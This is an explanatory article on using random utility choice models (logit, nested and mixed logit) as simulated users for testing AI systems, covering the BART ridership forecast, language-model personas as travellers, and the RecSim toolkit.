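# Random utility choice models as simulated users for testing AI systems

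## How random utility models turn preferences into choice probabilities

A random utility model is a statistical model of how people choose from a short list of options. It gives each option a utility, a number that represents the option's worth to the person choosing. It adds a random term for the influences on the choice that the analyst cannot observe, and assumes that the person picks the option with the highest total. These assumptions determine the probability that the person will choose each option. Economists and transport planners have used such models since the 1970s to forecast demand for cars and train lines. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same mathematics to train assistants on human preferences and to build simulated users for testing them.

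Suppose a developer has a version of an AI assistant that gives longer answers and wants to know whether users would like the change. Surveying a few thousand of them is slow, and the developer would have to pay for another survey with each new version. But the developer may already have records of users choosing between two or three answers to the same question. A random utility model fitted to those records can stand in for the users. The developer describes the new answers by attributes the old ones also had, such as length or tone, and computes how a simulated population would choose. Whether the result can be trusted depends on a few assumptions, most of which are visible in the model's formula.

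### From utility to probability

Call the options open to a person on one occasion the choice set, and each option in it an alternative. The utility of alternative i is

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

where Vᵢ is the systematic part and εᵢ the random part. Analysts usually make the systematic part a weighted sum of attributes, V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, in which the x's might be an answer's length and the number of sources it cites, and the β's, the taste coefficients, are how much people care about each. The random part covers the rest: the user was in a hurry, or liked a turn of phrase that nobody recorded. The randomness describes the analyst's ignorance. The person choosing may know perfectly well why they chose as they did.

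The idea comes mainly from three people. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare things using noisy internal impressions, so the same person can judge the same pair differently on different days. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, started from an axiom about choice probabilities: the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. From this he derived the formula that the probabilities must follow. The economist Daniel McFadden connected both men's work to the theory of consumer demand. He set out the model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper that appeared as a book chapter in 1974. He later recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to find a practical way to use these ideas in empirical models. The approach had its first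 large forecasting test in the planning for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system.

To get from utilities to probabilities, the analyst has to choose a distribution for the noise. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a long right tail, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−μx)). Its variance is π²/(6μ²), so a large μ means little noise. The transport researcher Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, reaches the choice formula by reducing a contest among many alternatives to a contest between two:

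1. A person chooses alternative i if its utility beats the best of the others. Only one rival matters, although nobody knows beforehand which one it will be.
2. The probability that every rival falls below some level u is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The product is exp(−exp(−μu) · Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)), with the sum running over the rivals. This is another Gumbel distribution with the same μ, centred on V\* = (1/μ) ln Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ). The best rival therefore behaves like a single alternative with systematic utility V\*.
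3. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same μ follows the logistic distribution. Alternative i beats the best rival with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(Vᵢ − V\*))).
4. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(μVᵢ), and putting back the sum that exp(μV\*) stands for, gives

P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

where the sum now covers the whole choice set, i included.

This is the multinomial logit model, whose formula machine-learning researchers call the softmax. With only two alternatives, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V_A − V_B))). As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out, developers use this model to fine-tune language models, including ChatGPT, on human feedback.

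Modelers use Gumbel noise instead of Gaussian noise mostly for convenience. With Gaussian noise, the two-alternative case is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and the general case, the probit model, has no closed formula. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, judges that numerical integration for probit is either too inaccurate or requires too much computation once there are more than a few alternatives. He also gives a reason unrelated to convenience. The Gumbel is one of the few distributions that can arise as the maximum of many random quantities, so it would suit people who value an option by the best outcome they can imagine from it. It is not known whether users of an AI assistant think that way.

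If three responses to a question have systematic utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and μ is 1, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 5.37. Dividing each by the sum gives choice shares of 51, 31 and 19 per cent (they add to 101 because of rounding), so users still choose the worst response almost a fifth of the time.

Adding 10 to all three utilities doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the extra factor cancels, so only differences in utility matter. Choices among an assistant's responses can therefore reveal which one people prefer, but not whether all the responses are good or all are terrible. To learn that, the developer has to add a different kind of option, such as closing the window without using any of the responses.

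### Scale, and why the data cannot isolate it

The scale parameter μ sets the size of utility differences relative to the noise. Doubling it in the example changes the shares to 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The ranking stays the same, but people follow it more consistently.

In the formula, μ always multiplies a utility, so a population with taste coefficients of 1 and a scale of 2 has the same choice probabilities as a population with coefficients of 2 and a scale of 1. No amount of choice data from one population can distinguish the two cases. Software therefore fixes μ at 1, so every coefficient it reports is a taste multiplied by a scale.

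Differences in coefficients between groups can reflect either taste or noise. If the coefficient on brevity is 0.8 among engineers and 0.4 among students, the students may care half as much about brevity, or they may care equally and click more carelessly. If all the students' coefficients are half the engineers', extra noise is the simpler explanation, but if only the brevity coefficient is lower, tastes differ. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a choice experiment on the ethical principles that people want from AI systems, applied a test that separates differences in taste from differences in scale across groups of respondents, because either can bias the estimates of a plain logit. Based on the result, it then used a model that allows for both.

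Ratios of coefficients avoid this problem because the scale cancels. Willingness to pay, for example, is the coefficient on a feature divided by the coefficient on price, with the sign reversed. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses it to express in money what a language model "prefers" when it makes choices for someone.

Forecast shares also depend on the scale. AI developers often report a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which people prefer the new version to the old. With identical tastes, a utility gap of 0.5 gives a win rate of 62 per cent at a scale of 1 and 73 per cent at a scale of 2. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the new version is better, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about 130 comparisons if the true win rate is 62 per cent and about 35 if it is 73 per cent. A developer who planned a test using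 simulated users with too little noise would therefore collect far too few comparisons from real people.

The scale is likely to be wrong. Paid annotators reading two answers side by side with a list of instructions are likely to be more consistent than customers on their phones. Betancourt warns more generally that hypothetical and actual choices can imply different utilities, which is why economists distinguish stated from revealed preferences. Choice Modelling Academy's course slides *Predictions and elasticities* (2025) treat correcting the scale as an ordinary part of forecasting. The forecaster compares the model's behaviour with outside evidence, such as official guidelines, and adjusts the scale until the two agree. There may not be much outside evidence for a new kind of AI product.

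### Near-identical alternatives

In logit, the sums cancel in the ratio P(i)/P(j), leaving exp(μ(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)). The odds between two alternatives therefore depend only on those two, whatever else is in the choice set. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), matters a great deal for testing and is the axiom that Luce started from.

When IIA holds, an analyst who knows the choice probabilities for ten responses can calculate those for any five by dividing each of the five probabilities by their sum, without refitting the model. For the same reason, results from many choice sets are easy to combine.

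Suppose an assistant offers one concise answer and one detailed answer, and users split 50/50. The developer then adds a second detailed answer that differs from the first by a few words. Logit gives all three answers the same utility, so it predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time. The concise answer's predicted share falls from 50 to 33 per cent, even though the new answer offers its supporters nothing new. If half of the users want brevity and the other half want detail, the concise answer will actually keep its 50 per cent, and the detailed answers will get 25 per cent each.

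Transport researchers illustrate this problem with buses. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, a car and a bus take equally long and each has half of the travellers. If some of the buses are painted another colour, counting the colours as separate alternatives lowers the car's predicted share to a third. The same error occurs when an alternative is removed. Rodríguez's lecture notes describe a logit model fitted to travellers who split evenly between one mode and a pair of equivalent buses. When one of the buses disappears, the model predicts a 2:1 split between the first mode and the remaining bus. The sensible forecast is 1:1, because the riders of the missing bus would board the other one.

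This is a practical problem for anyone testing AI systems on simulated users, because language models often produce near-duplicate answers. If a logit population picks the best of six answers, five from one language model and one from another, the first model gets extra votes simply because it has more entries.

There are two standard repairs. *Nested logit* lets the noise terms of similar alternatives move together. The analyst sorts the alternatives into groups, called nests, and gives each nest a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the nest's members are as unrelated as in plain logit, and as λ approaches 0 they become perfect substitutes. The choice then splits into two logits, one for the nest and one for the alternative within it:

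P(i) = P(nest) · P(i given nest)

The probability of choosing a nest is proportional to (Σ exp(μVⱼ/λ))^λ, where the sum is over the nest's members. If all three answers have utility 0, this is 2^λ for the nest of two detailed answers and 1 for the concise answer, which is alone in its nest. The concise answer is therefore chosen with probability 1/(1 + 2^λ), which rises from a third at λ = 1 towards a half as λ goes to 0. IIA still holds inside each nest. A weakness of the model is that someone has to choose the nests, and answers can be similar in length, tone or the advice they give.

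*Mixed logit* puts the similarity into people's tastes instead. Each person has their own coefficients β, and the population has a distribution g(β) of them. Each person chooses by plain logit, and the population's share is the average:

P(i) = ∫ L(i | β) g(β) dβ

where L(i | β) is the logit probability for someone with tastes β. When g consists of a few discrete types, it is a latent class model ("latent" because nobody observes who belongs to which type). IIA holds for each person and fails for the population, because a new detailed answer draws its support mainly from people who like detail.

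How well this works depends on how strong the users' tastes are. Each row of the table starts from a 50/50 split and shows the shares after adding the second detailed answer. In the rows with two types of user, half of the users give the concise answer a higher utility than the detailed one, by the gap shown, and the other half do the opposite.

| Model | Concise | Detailed, first | Detailed, second |
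|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 41 | 29 | 29 |
| Two types, utility gap of 2 | 43 | 29 | 29 |
| Two types, utility gap of 4 | 49 | 26 | 26 |
| Two types who never cross over | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Nested logit with λ = 0.5 and two types with a gap of 2 give almost the same shares here, although everyone has the same tastes in the first model and the second has two groups with different tastes. A developer deciding whether to offer a "brief answers" setting would want to know which is true, but could learn little about that from these shares.

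A wrong scale also does more harm when users' tastes differ, because it can change which answer wins. When everyone has the same tastes, it changes only the margin of victory. Suppose 60 per cent of users mildly prefer answer B, by 0.5, and 40 per cent strongly prefer answer A, by 2. At a scale of 1, A gets 58 per cent of the votes, because noise reverses many of the mild preferences and few of the strong ones. At a scale of 4, almost everyone votes for the answer they prefer, and A's share falls to 47 per cent.

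The analyst must also choose the shape of g(β). A normal distribution is a common choice because it is simple, but if the coefficient on accuracy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16 per cent of the simulated users will prefer less accurate answers. A lognormal distribution avoids this because its values are always positive. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies mixed logit to training language models on human preferences, notes that richer distributions are more realistic but harder to interpret, slower to compute and harder to determine from the data.

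### What the approximation theorem guarantees

People often justify using mixed logit by citing a theorem that it can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) states the result more carefully.

Their theorem applies to a population of utility maximisers. The observed attributes of the alternatives and the observed characteristics of the people must lie within closed and bounded ranges. Each choice set must contain distinct alternatives, up to some fixed maximum number. Utility must be a bounded, continuous function of all its observed and unobserved inputs. The unobserved part must vary smoothly with the observed part, and ties must have probability zero. Under these conditions, for any positive tolerance, a single mixed logit can match the population's choice probabilities to within that tolerance for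 every kind of person and every permitted choice set.

This result is strong, but it guarantees only that an approximating model exists. The variables in that model are functions of the attributes and characteristics. The theorem does not specify these functions, and the proof builds them from polynomials, possibly a great many. The guarantee does not extend to a mixed logit with three measured attributes and normally distributed coefficients, which is roughly what people fit in practice. McFadden and Train note that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which family of taste distributions to use or how many terms are enough. They add that the data may not suffice to identify a good approximation, or the estimates may grow without bound, though they consider the latter rarely a practical problem. They also report simulation studies in which latent class models with few classes captured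 quite complex patterns of taste, and they provide a statistical test for whether a given mixture is adequate.

A simulation by Betancourt shows how hard identification can be. He simulated 15,000 choices among ten alternatives in three nests, with λ set to 0.65, 0.4 and 0.8, and then fitted plain logit, which he knew to be the wrong model. It reproduced the choice counts very well and recovered the true choice probabilities, but its estimates of the utilities were far off. The correct nested model recovered the utilities but left enormous uncertainty about the λ's. All of the choices came from a single choice set, and learning how people choose when the options change requires choices from several different sets.

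So a good fit on existing data is weak evidence about a new product. Even with McFadden and Train's theorem, a developer who wants to forecast the effect of adding an answer needs data in which some users saw two answers to a question and others saw three, including cases where the added answer was nearly the same as one of the others.

It also does not cover people whose choices do not fit a random utility model at all. Every random utility model satisfies a condition called regularity, which means that adding an alternative to a choice set never raises the share of another alternative. If each person's utilities, including the random parts, stay fixed when an option is added, some people may switch to the new option, but nobody has a reason to switch between two old ones. Each old share can therefore only fall or stay the same. According to Indiana University's course slides *Random Utility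 Models 2*, mixed logit and the family of models that includes nested logit can violate IIA, but they all satisfy regularity.

In decoy experiments, people sometimes choose an option more often after a similar but inferior one is added. A random utility model cannot reproduce this with any distribution of tastes. McFadden and Train mention an older model, nicknamed "mother logit", that can. It lets the value of each alternative depend on the attributes of all the others, so it can fit practically any smooth pattern of choice. But the fitted model need not correspond to people maximising anything, so it is more useful for detecting that a random utility model has failed than for building a population of simulated users.

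### Building a synthetic population

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to estimate the coefficients. It finds the values under which the observed choices were most probable by maximising the sum of ln P(chosen alternative) over all the choices in the data. This is quick for plain logit. For mixed logit the integral has no closed form, so the software draws many sets of tastes from a trial distribution, computes the joint probability of a given person's choices under each draw, averages over the draws, and then adjusts the distribution to increase the average. Each person's choices must be taken together for the model to capture that a user who picked the short answer on Monday tends to pick it on Tuesday as well.

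*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a latent class model of how people judge the allocation of humanitarian aid, lists rules of thumb for how much data choice models need. Practitioners ask for at least 500 appearances of each attribute level and about 200 respondents in each subgroup of interest. Choice models built on neural networks need at least 50 observations per network weight. For small samples, the established alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian version of mixed logit, which estimates each person's tastes partly from everyone else's.

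Developers usually want to forecast the behaviour of people other than those in the data. Choice Modelling Academy notes that real forecasting would likely require adjusting the sample of respondents. For example, if half of the annotators are programmers but only a tenth of the customers are, the programmers' choices need less weight.

Then comes calibration, which means setting parameters so that the model's choice frequencies match those of the real population. Apart from the scale, the usual instrument is a constant αᵢ for each alternative. SANDAG, the regional planning agency for San Diego, adds such constants to its travel model to bring it reasonably close to observed data, and describes them as reflecting attributes that the model leaves out as well as measurement error. The formula becomes

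P(i) = exp(Vᵢ + αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ + αⱼ)

with μ fixed at 1. A common way to find the constants is to add to each one the logarithm of the observed share divided by the predicted share. If the three responses in the earlier example had observed shares of 45, 35 and 20 per cent instead of 51, 31 and 19, the adjustments would be about −0.12, +0.13 and +0.07. With one choice set and identical people a single round is exact; with a varied population the analyst repeats it until the shares settle. Any change of scale has to come first, since it shifts all the shares.

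Calibrating the constants makes the model match the known shares whatever caused the mismatch, so a perfect match afterwards is not evidence that the model is right. If the response being tested is one that nobody has seen yet, it has no observed share from which to estimate a constant. The developer can borrow the constant of the most similar existing response or set it to zero, but either value is a guess.

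Once the parameters are set, a few lines of code can generate the population. The code draws a set of tastes β from g(β) for each simulated person and keeps it fixed across that person's choices. For each choice, it computes the systematic utility of every alternative, adds fresh Gumbel noise to each, and picks the alternative with the highest total. Gumbel noise with a scale of 1 can be generated as −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

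The most important step to check is that the simulation draws tastes once per person and noise once per choice. When the population of two types with a utility gap of 2 chooses between one concise and one detailed answer, its choices split 50/50 overall, as they would in a population where everyone is indifferent. But if everyone chooses twice, 79 per cent of the first population make the same choice both times, compared with 50 per cent of the second. Redrawing tastes at every choice turns the first population into the second without changing any of the overall shares. An assistant that learns its users' preferences would then have nothing to learn, and personalisation would appear useless in the test.

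For a single choice set, this simulation is not necessary, because averaging the formula over the taste distribution gives the choice shares directly. Simulating individual people becomes useful when the system under test sets the next options based on each person's previous choice.

The last step is to test the population on choices that were not used to fit it. The minimum is to hold back a random tenth of the choices. It is better to hold back whole people, to test whether the taste distribution extends to new people, and whole choice sets, to test whether the substitution pattern extends to new sets. A usual measure is the pseudo-R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of a null model, such as one that gives all alternatives equal probability. A low value may mean that the model is bad or only that people choose inconsistently. In the example with shares of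 51, 31 and 19 per cent, even the *true* model has an expected pseudo-R² of only 0.07, because the choices are mostly noise. At double the scale, the figure is 0.24. Comparing predicted with observed shares for each choice set is therefore often more informative.

Researchers can also test a fitting procedure on a synthetic population whose tastes they set themselves. *AllotNet* does this, and Betancourt's exercise works on the same principle. A procedure that fails to recover these known tastes is unlikely to recover real ones. Success shows that the estimation works when the model's assumptions are true, but not whether those assumptions hold for real people.

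### Language models in the role of users

Much recent work instead simulates users through persona prompting, in which a developer gives a language model a description of a person (age, job, habits, patience with technology) and asks it to respond as that person would. *MatrAIx* (2026) does this at a very large scale. Its simulated users answer surveys, talk to chatbots, and operate websites and apps. In 18,189 trials across eight tasks, the researchers recorded responses such as hesitation after a price increase and willingness to continue after an assistant failed.

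Language models are attractive as simulated users because they can take in an answer directly and write a follow-up question. A logit model cannot hold a conversation, and someone must reduce each answer to a list of attributes before the model can compute anything.

A persona has no parameters estimated from choices. It comes with no stated scale or taste distribution, and nothing in the method ensures that its choices satisfy regularity or treat near-duplicates sensibly. *MatrAIx* had human judges and language models assess how well it had extracted personas from material about real people. This checks the descriptions, which could be accurate even if the simulated choices were too consistent or too similar across personas.

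A developer can still measure these properties from outside by giving the language model many designed choice sets and fitting a choice model to its answers. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* does this in one setting. It treats the language model as a single decision-maker with one set of coefficients, so it uses plain logit rather than mixed logit, which is meant for a population of people who differ. When the same language model plays a thousand personas, any differences in taste between them have to come from the descriptions in the prompts. Data from real people are needed to tell whether those differences are as large as the ones between real people and run in the same directions.

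## Travel demand: the BART forecast and language models as travellers

The best-known test of a random utility model against later behaviour began in the early 1970s, while the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) system was under construction around San Francisco. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls wanting to test logit on a hard problem, forecasting demand for a way of travelling that nobody there had used yet.

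Planners at the time relied on gravity models. The analyst divides a city into zones and assumes that the number of trips between two zones rises with their size, measured in people or jobs, and falls with the travel time between them. Adding people up by zone discards details such as whether someone has a car available when they need to leave, and such a model is hard to use for evaluating a new rail line. McFadden's group studied individual commuters instead. They ran a survey in 1972 and a larger one in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, once BART was running.

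### How logit can forecast a new mode

Kenneth Train, a member of the group, described one of its models in a conference paper, *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). The model is a multinomial logit fitted to the commutes of 771 people before BART service was available to them. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The attributes include the cost of the trip relative to the person's wage and the minutes spent riding, walking and waiting. The model also includes household characteristics, such as the number of cars per driver.

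The coefficient on walking time was −0.0689 per minute of the round trip. Ten extra minutes of walking lower the utility of taking the bus by 0.69, which halves the odds of choosing it over driving alone. Ten extra minutes on board lower the utility by 0.26, which reduces those odds by about a quarter.

A BART trip also consists of walking, waiting, riding and paying a fare. The group could calculate these for each person's home and workplace and multiply them by the coefficients estimated from bus and car trips to get a systematic utility for an alternative that did not exist at the time of the first survey. They added three such alternatives, for people who would reach the station on foot, by bus or by car. Because of IIA, this only added three terms to the sum in the logit formula.

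The group also had to decide which alternatives were available to each person. They ruled out driving alone for households without a car, and any public transport route with more than three transfers or more than four hours of weighted travel time each way.

The constant for each alternative covers comfort, fear of crime and other unmeasured attributes. The group gave walking to BART the same constant as walking to a bus, and driving to BART the same constant as driving to a bus.

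### The forecast and the outcome

McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, reports the result that made the method famous. For a sample of 631 commuters, the model predicted that 6.3 per cent would take BART to work, and 6.2 per cent did. The official 1973 forecast was about 15 per cent of work trips, which McFadden attributes to loose gravity-model calculations "with a dollop of BART boosterism". BART's forecast of total ridership was also too high. Melvin Webber, who worked on a study of BART's effects, reports in ACCESS Magazine that BART initially expected 258,500 riders in 1975, evidently per weekday, and got 131,400.

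The match between 6.3 and 6.2 is less impressive than it looks. Train compared predicted and actual shares twice, and the figures in the Nobel lecture come from the second comparison. The table shows both comparisons, in per cent of commuters.

| Way of getting to work | All alternatives: predicted | All alternatives: actual | Without walking to BART: predicted | Without walking to BART: actual |
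|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With all seven alternatives in the choice set, the model put 12.3 per cent of commuters on BART, which was almost twice the actual share and closer to the official forecast of 15 per cent. The excess came from overpredicting how many people would walk to the station. The model predicted about 48 in a sample of some 635, but only four did. Train then removed those four people from the sample, removed walking to BART from everybody's choice set, and recomputed the shares. The famous figures come from the remaining 631 commuters.

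Train presented the second comparison as a diagnostic check of how well the model did without the alternative it had got badly wrong. Both of McFadden's accounts present these figures as the forecast itself and don't mention the exclusion. He does say the group was lucky. The standard error of the 6.3 per cent was 2.5 percentage points, so anything from about 1 to 11 per cent would have been compatible with the model. He also writes in his 2002 article that the forecast was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because the group had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would use the bus with BART available.

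The model predicted individual choices less well than totals. McFadden's figures imply that its average predicted probability of taking BART was 29 per cent for the 39 people in the second comparison who took it, against 5 per cent for everyone else. The model therefore separated likely riders from unlikely ones quite well, but it still gave the actual riders an average 71 per cent chance of travelling some other way.

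The comparison is also a little unfair to the official forecast. The logit coefficients came from before BART, but the inputs described the commuters of 1975 and an approximation of that year's transport network. An official forecasting in 1973 had to guess these inputs as well. Webber remembers McFadden projecting, before the trains ran, about half the ridership that BART expected. If he is right, that was a separate, earlier calculation.

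### Where the errors came from

Plain logit had overpredicted the use of public transport by 37 per cent. IIA was an obvious possible cause, since five of the seven alternatives were forms of public transport and probably competed for the same people. Train fitted two other models to the pre-BART data. In both, a commuter first chooses between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then picks a particular bus or train. One model, essentially a nested logit, overpredicted public transport use by 22 per cent, and the other by 35. Train concluded that IIA was not the primary cause, which seems right, although the improvement from 37 to 22 per cent is considerable.

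The borrowed constant caused more of the forecast error. When Train fitted a model to the choices people made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus, so something outside the measured attributes made the BART trip less appealing. The weights on the measured attributes transferred better. Train found no significant difference between bus and BART in how people valued time on board, walking, waiting for the first vehicle or waiting for a transfer, but with only about 40 BART riders in the sample, the test could have detected only large differences.

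McFadden writes that forecasters have since learned to ask people what they would do in carefully designed hypothetical situations, which helps them find out how people perceive an innovative product. Such answers could have given the group some evidence about the missing constant.

The remaining errors probably came from bad data. The group derived the 1975 walking times from a computer model of the network planned for 1980, which had many more bus lines. They deleted the lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks. The average walk to a bus was therefore 1.78 times as long in the earlier data as in the 1975 data, although the bus system had hardly changed. Because the simulated commuters of 1975 had much shorter walks to a bus stop than the real ones, too many of them took the bus. Train called this explanation tentative and planned to repeat the tests with walking times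 calculated by hand.

### Travel diaries written by a language model

Transport researchers now also use language models as travellers. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models*, Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, write one weekday's travel diary for each of 2,143 invented people, listing the times, purposes, modes and distances of their trips. They drew each person's employment, age, household size and number of cars from census data for a small area, and added details of the surroundings, such as population density and access to public transport.

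The researchers also set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a language model's word choices, to 0.5 for employed personas and 0.3 for the others, because they hypothesized that working people's travel varies more. This amounts to guessing the scale indirectly, since nobody knows how randomness in the choice of words translates into randomness in the choice between a bus and a car.

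For comparison, they generated diaries for the same personas with classical models. A negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, gave the number of trips, and multinomial logits gave each trip's purpose and mode.

The researchers fitted the classical models to Connecticut's 2016–2017 household travel survey, which covered about 8,400 households and 65,000 trips, and then scored the diaries from both those models and Llama 3 against the same survey. Llama 3 received only the census and land-use information in its prompt. Its training text may well have included descriptions of how Americans travel, but nobody had fitted it to the survey.

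To score a diary, the researchers looked up a cohort of real respondents with the same age bracket, employment status, income level, household size, number of cars and neighbourhood, and relaxed the match if they found fewer than ten people. The realism score is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1. One measures how close the number of trips is to the cohort's average. The other three compare distributions of trip purposes, travel modes and the time spent between trips, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

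JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P is the cohort's distribution, Q is the diary's, and KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log₂(A(x)/B(x)) measures how far A departs from B. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The score is 1 minus the divergence.

Llama 3's diaries averaged 0.485 and the classical models' diaries 0.455. When the researchers pooled all the diaries and compared them with the survey as a whole, the gap was wider, at 0.612 for Llama 3 against 0.435 for the classical models. The classical models did better on the number of trips in individual diaries and on the time between trips. Llama 3 did much better on trip purposes, and the results for travel modes were mixed. In the pooled comparison, the classical models kept only their lead on the time between trips.

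These scores are hard to interpret because a diary scores highest when it matches the cohort's average, so the measure can't separate lasting differences between people from variety within one person's day. Suppose half of a cohort drives everywhere and the other half walks everywhere. A diary with only car trips is perfectly realistic, but its mode score is just 0.69. A diary split equally between driving and walking scores 1, although nobody in the cohort travels that way. Scoring real diaries against their own cohorts would provide a useful baseline.

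For the same reason, the narrower spread of Llama 3's scores is ambiguous. Their standard deviation was 0.065, against 0.097 for the classical models. Golrokh Amin and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency, but the spread would also be narrow if Llama 3 had written a very similar day for everyone.

The classical models' poor results in the pooled comparison are also odd. A logit with a constant for every alternative exactly reproduces the average shares in the data used to fit it, so its modes and purposes should have been close to the survey's. Perhaps the personas differed too much from the survey's respondents, or perhaps the program picked the most probable option each time instead of drawing at random, which would assign nearly everyone to a car. Either way, the study is better evidence that Llama 3 can write plausible travel diaries than that it outperforms a carefully built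 choice model. It also tested only whether the diaries resembled existing travel, whereas the BART forecast concerned how people would respond to a change.

### GPT-4o's value of travel time

Forecasting a response to change requires the right weights on attributes. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) measured these weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o and estimated its value of travel time, which is its willingness to pay for an hour saved.

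Yan and colleagues took the questions from a 2001 survey of human drivers by Calfee and colleagues. Each question lists 13 options for a drive that differ in price, duration and whether there are trucks on the road, and the respondent ranks all 13. They crossed six price levels with four trip purposes, four hourly wages, and two categories each of sex, age and education, and collected 60 responses from GPT-4o for each of the 768 combinations. Every level of each factor occurs with every level of the others, so the effects of the factors can be estimated separately.

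They analysed the rankings with a rank-ordered logit, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The respondent picks the best of 13 options, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the logit probabilities of these choices. One ranking therefore contains much more information than one choice.

With the original survey's prices, GPT-4o valued an hour at $7.92 on average, within the range of the human estimates, which run from $6.02 to $10.56 after adjusting for inflation. This is a good match to that survey, but it is weak evidence because human estimates of the value of time vary so much between studies. In the survey by Calfee and colleagues, an hour was worth 14 to 26 per cent of the hourly wage. In Train's model of Bay Area commuters, an hour of driving was worth 227 per cent of the hourly wage, which was higher than he expected.

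Income affected GPT-4o's answers less than it affects people's. When the persona's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value of an hour of travel rose by only 30 per cent, from $6.74 to $8.77. The income elasticity, roughly the percentage change in the value of time when income rises by 1 per cent, was below 0.3 in every version of the experiment. Yan and colleagues report that human elasticities are significantly higher and differ between business trips, commuting and other travel, whereas GPT-4o's were nearly the same for all purposes. A planner who tested a new road toll on these simulated travellers would probably underestimate how differently rich and poor drivers respond.

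The effect of the price level is more worrying for forecasting. Five of the six price lists are identical except that every price is multiplied by a constant. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, a wage of $25 an hour and a business trip, the published regressions imply a value of time of about $11 an hour with the cheapest of these lists and $43 with the most expensive, where every price is five times as high. The estimate therefore rose about fourfold. It would have stayed the same if GPT-4o had a fixed value of time, and it would have risen fivefold if GPT-4o had ignored the prices and produced the same rankings each time.

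People's estimated value of time also rises when a survey offers them more expensive trade-offs. Yan and colleagues count this as a similarity between people and language models, but they do not compare the size of the effect in each. McFadden's method relies on the weights staying much the same when the alternatives change, so a simulated driver whose value of time quadruples when the listed prices change is a poor basis for forecasting the effect of a new toll.

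The value of time also does not depend on the scale, so GPT-4o could match it exactly and still choose much more consistently than real drivers do. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse on these tests.

Commuting is an unusually favourable case for simulated users of any kind. The researchers could list every way a Bay Area worker might get to work, since there were at most seven. They could estimate the minutes and fares of a BART trip without observing any riders. In 1975 they could also go back and ask the same people how they travelled. Only those interviews revealed that the model had predicted 48 people walking to the station when four did. Someone testing an AI assistant faces an almost unlimited set of possible responses, has no natural unit for measuring their clarity or tact, and usually has no record of what the same users chose after the new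 version came out.

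## Recommender systems: RecSim, SlateQ and their simulated viewers

Recommender systems are programs that decide which videos, films or products a website shows each visitor. Clicking on a video changes which videos a person is shown next and may also change their tastes, whereas a commuter's decision to drive doesn't change which trains run the next morning. Recommender systems therefore have to be tested on simulated users who choose repeatedly and whose tastes can change.

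In 2019 researchers at Google released RecSim, an open-source toolkit for building simulated users. The paper *RECSIM* (Ie et al., 2019) describes four parts. The user model is a probability distribution from which the program draws each viewer's interests, patience and other characteristics. The document model does the same for the items, with characteristics such as topic, length and quality. The choice model determines which item, if any, the viewer picks from the displayed list. The transition model then changes the viewer. For example, watching a video may strengthen an interest, use up time or lower satisfaction.

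At each step, the recommender receives candidate items and the viewer's visible characteristics, and returns a list. RecSim uses the choice model to simulate the viewer's choice, updates the viewer, and passes the click back to the recommender. The designer decides what the recommender can observe. Usually it can observe an item's topic but has to infer the viewer's interests from clicks.

### One step of a simulated session

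The best-documented use of these viewers is a test of SlateQ, a method for recommending whole lists ("slates"). *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the test. Each viewer has an interest between −1 and 1 in each of 20 topics. The recommender gets ten candidate videos and shows three. Viewers see a video's topic before clicking but learn its quality only by watching.

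The logit version of the choice rule is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / (exp(V₀) + Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ))

where Vᵢ is the viewer's interest in video i's topic, V₀ is the utility of clicking nothing, and the sum covers the displayed videos.

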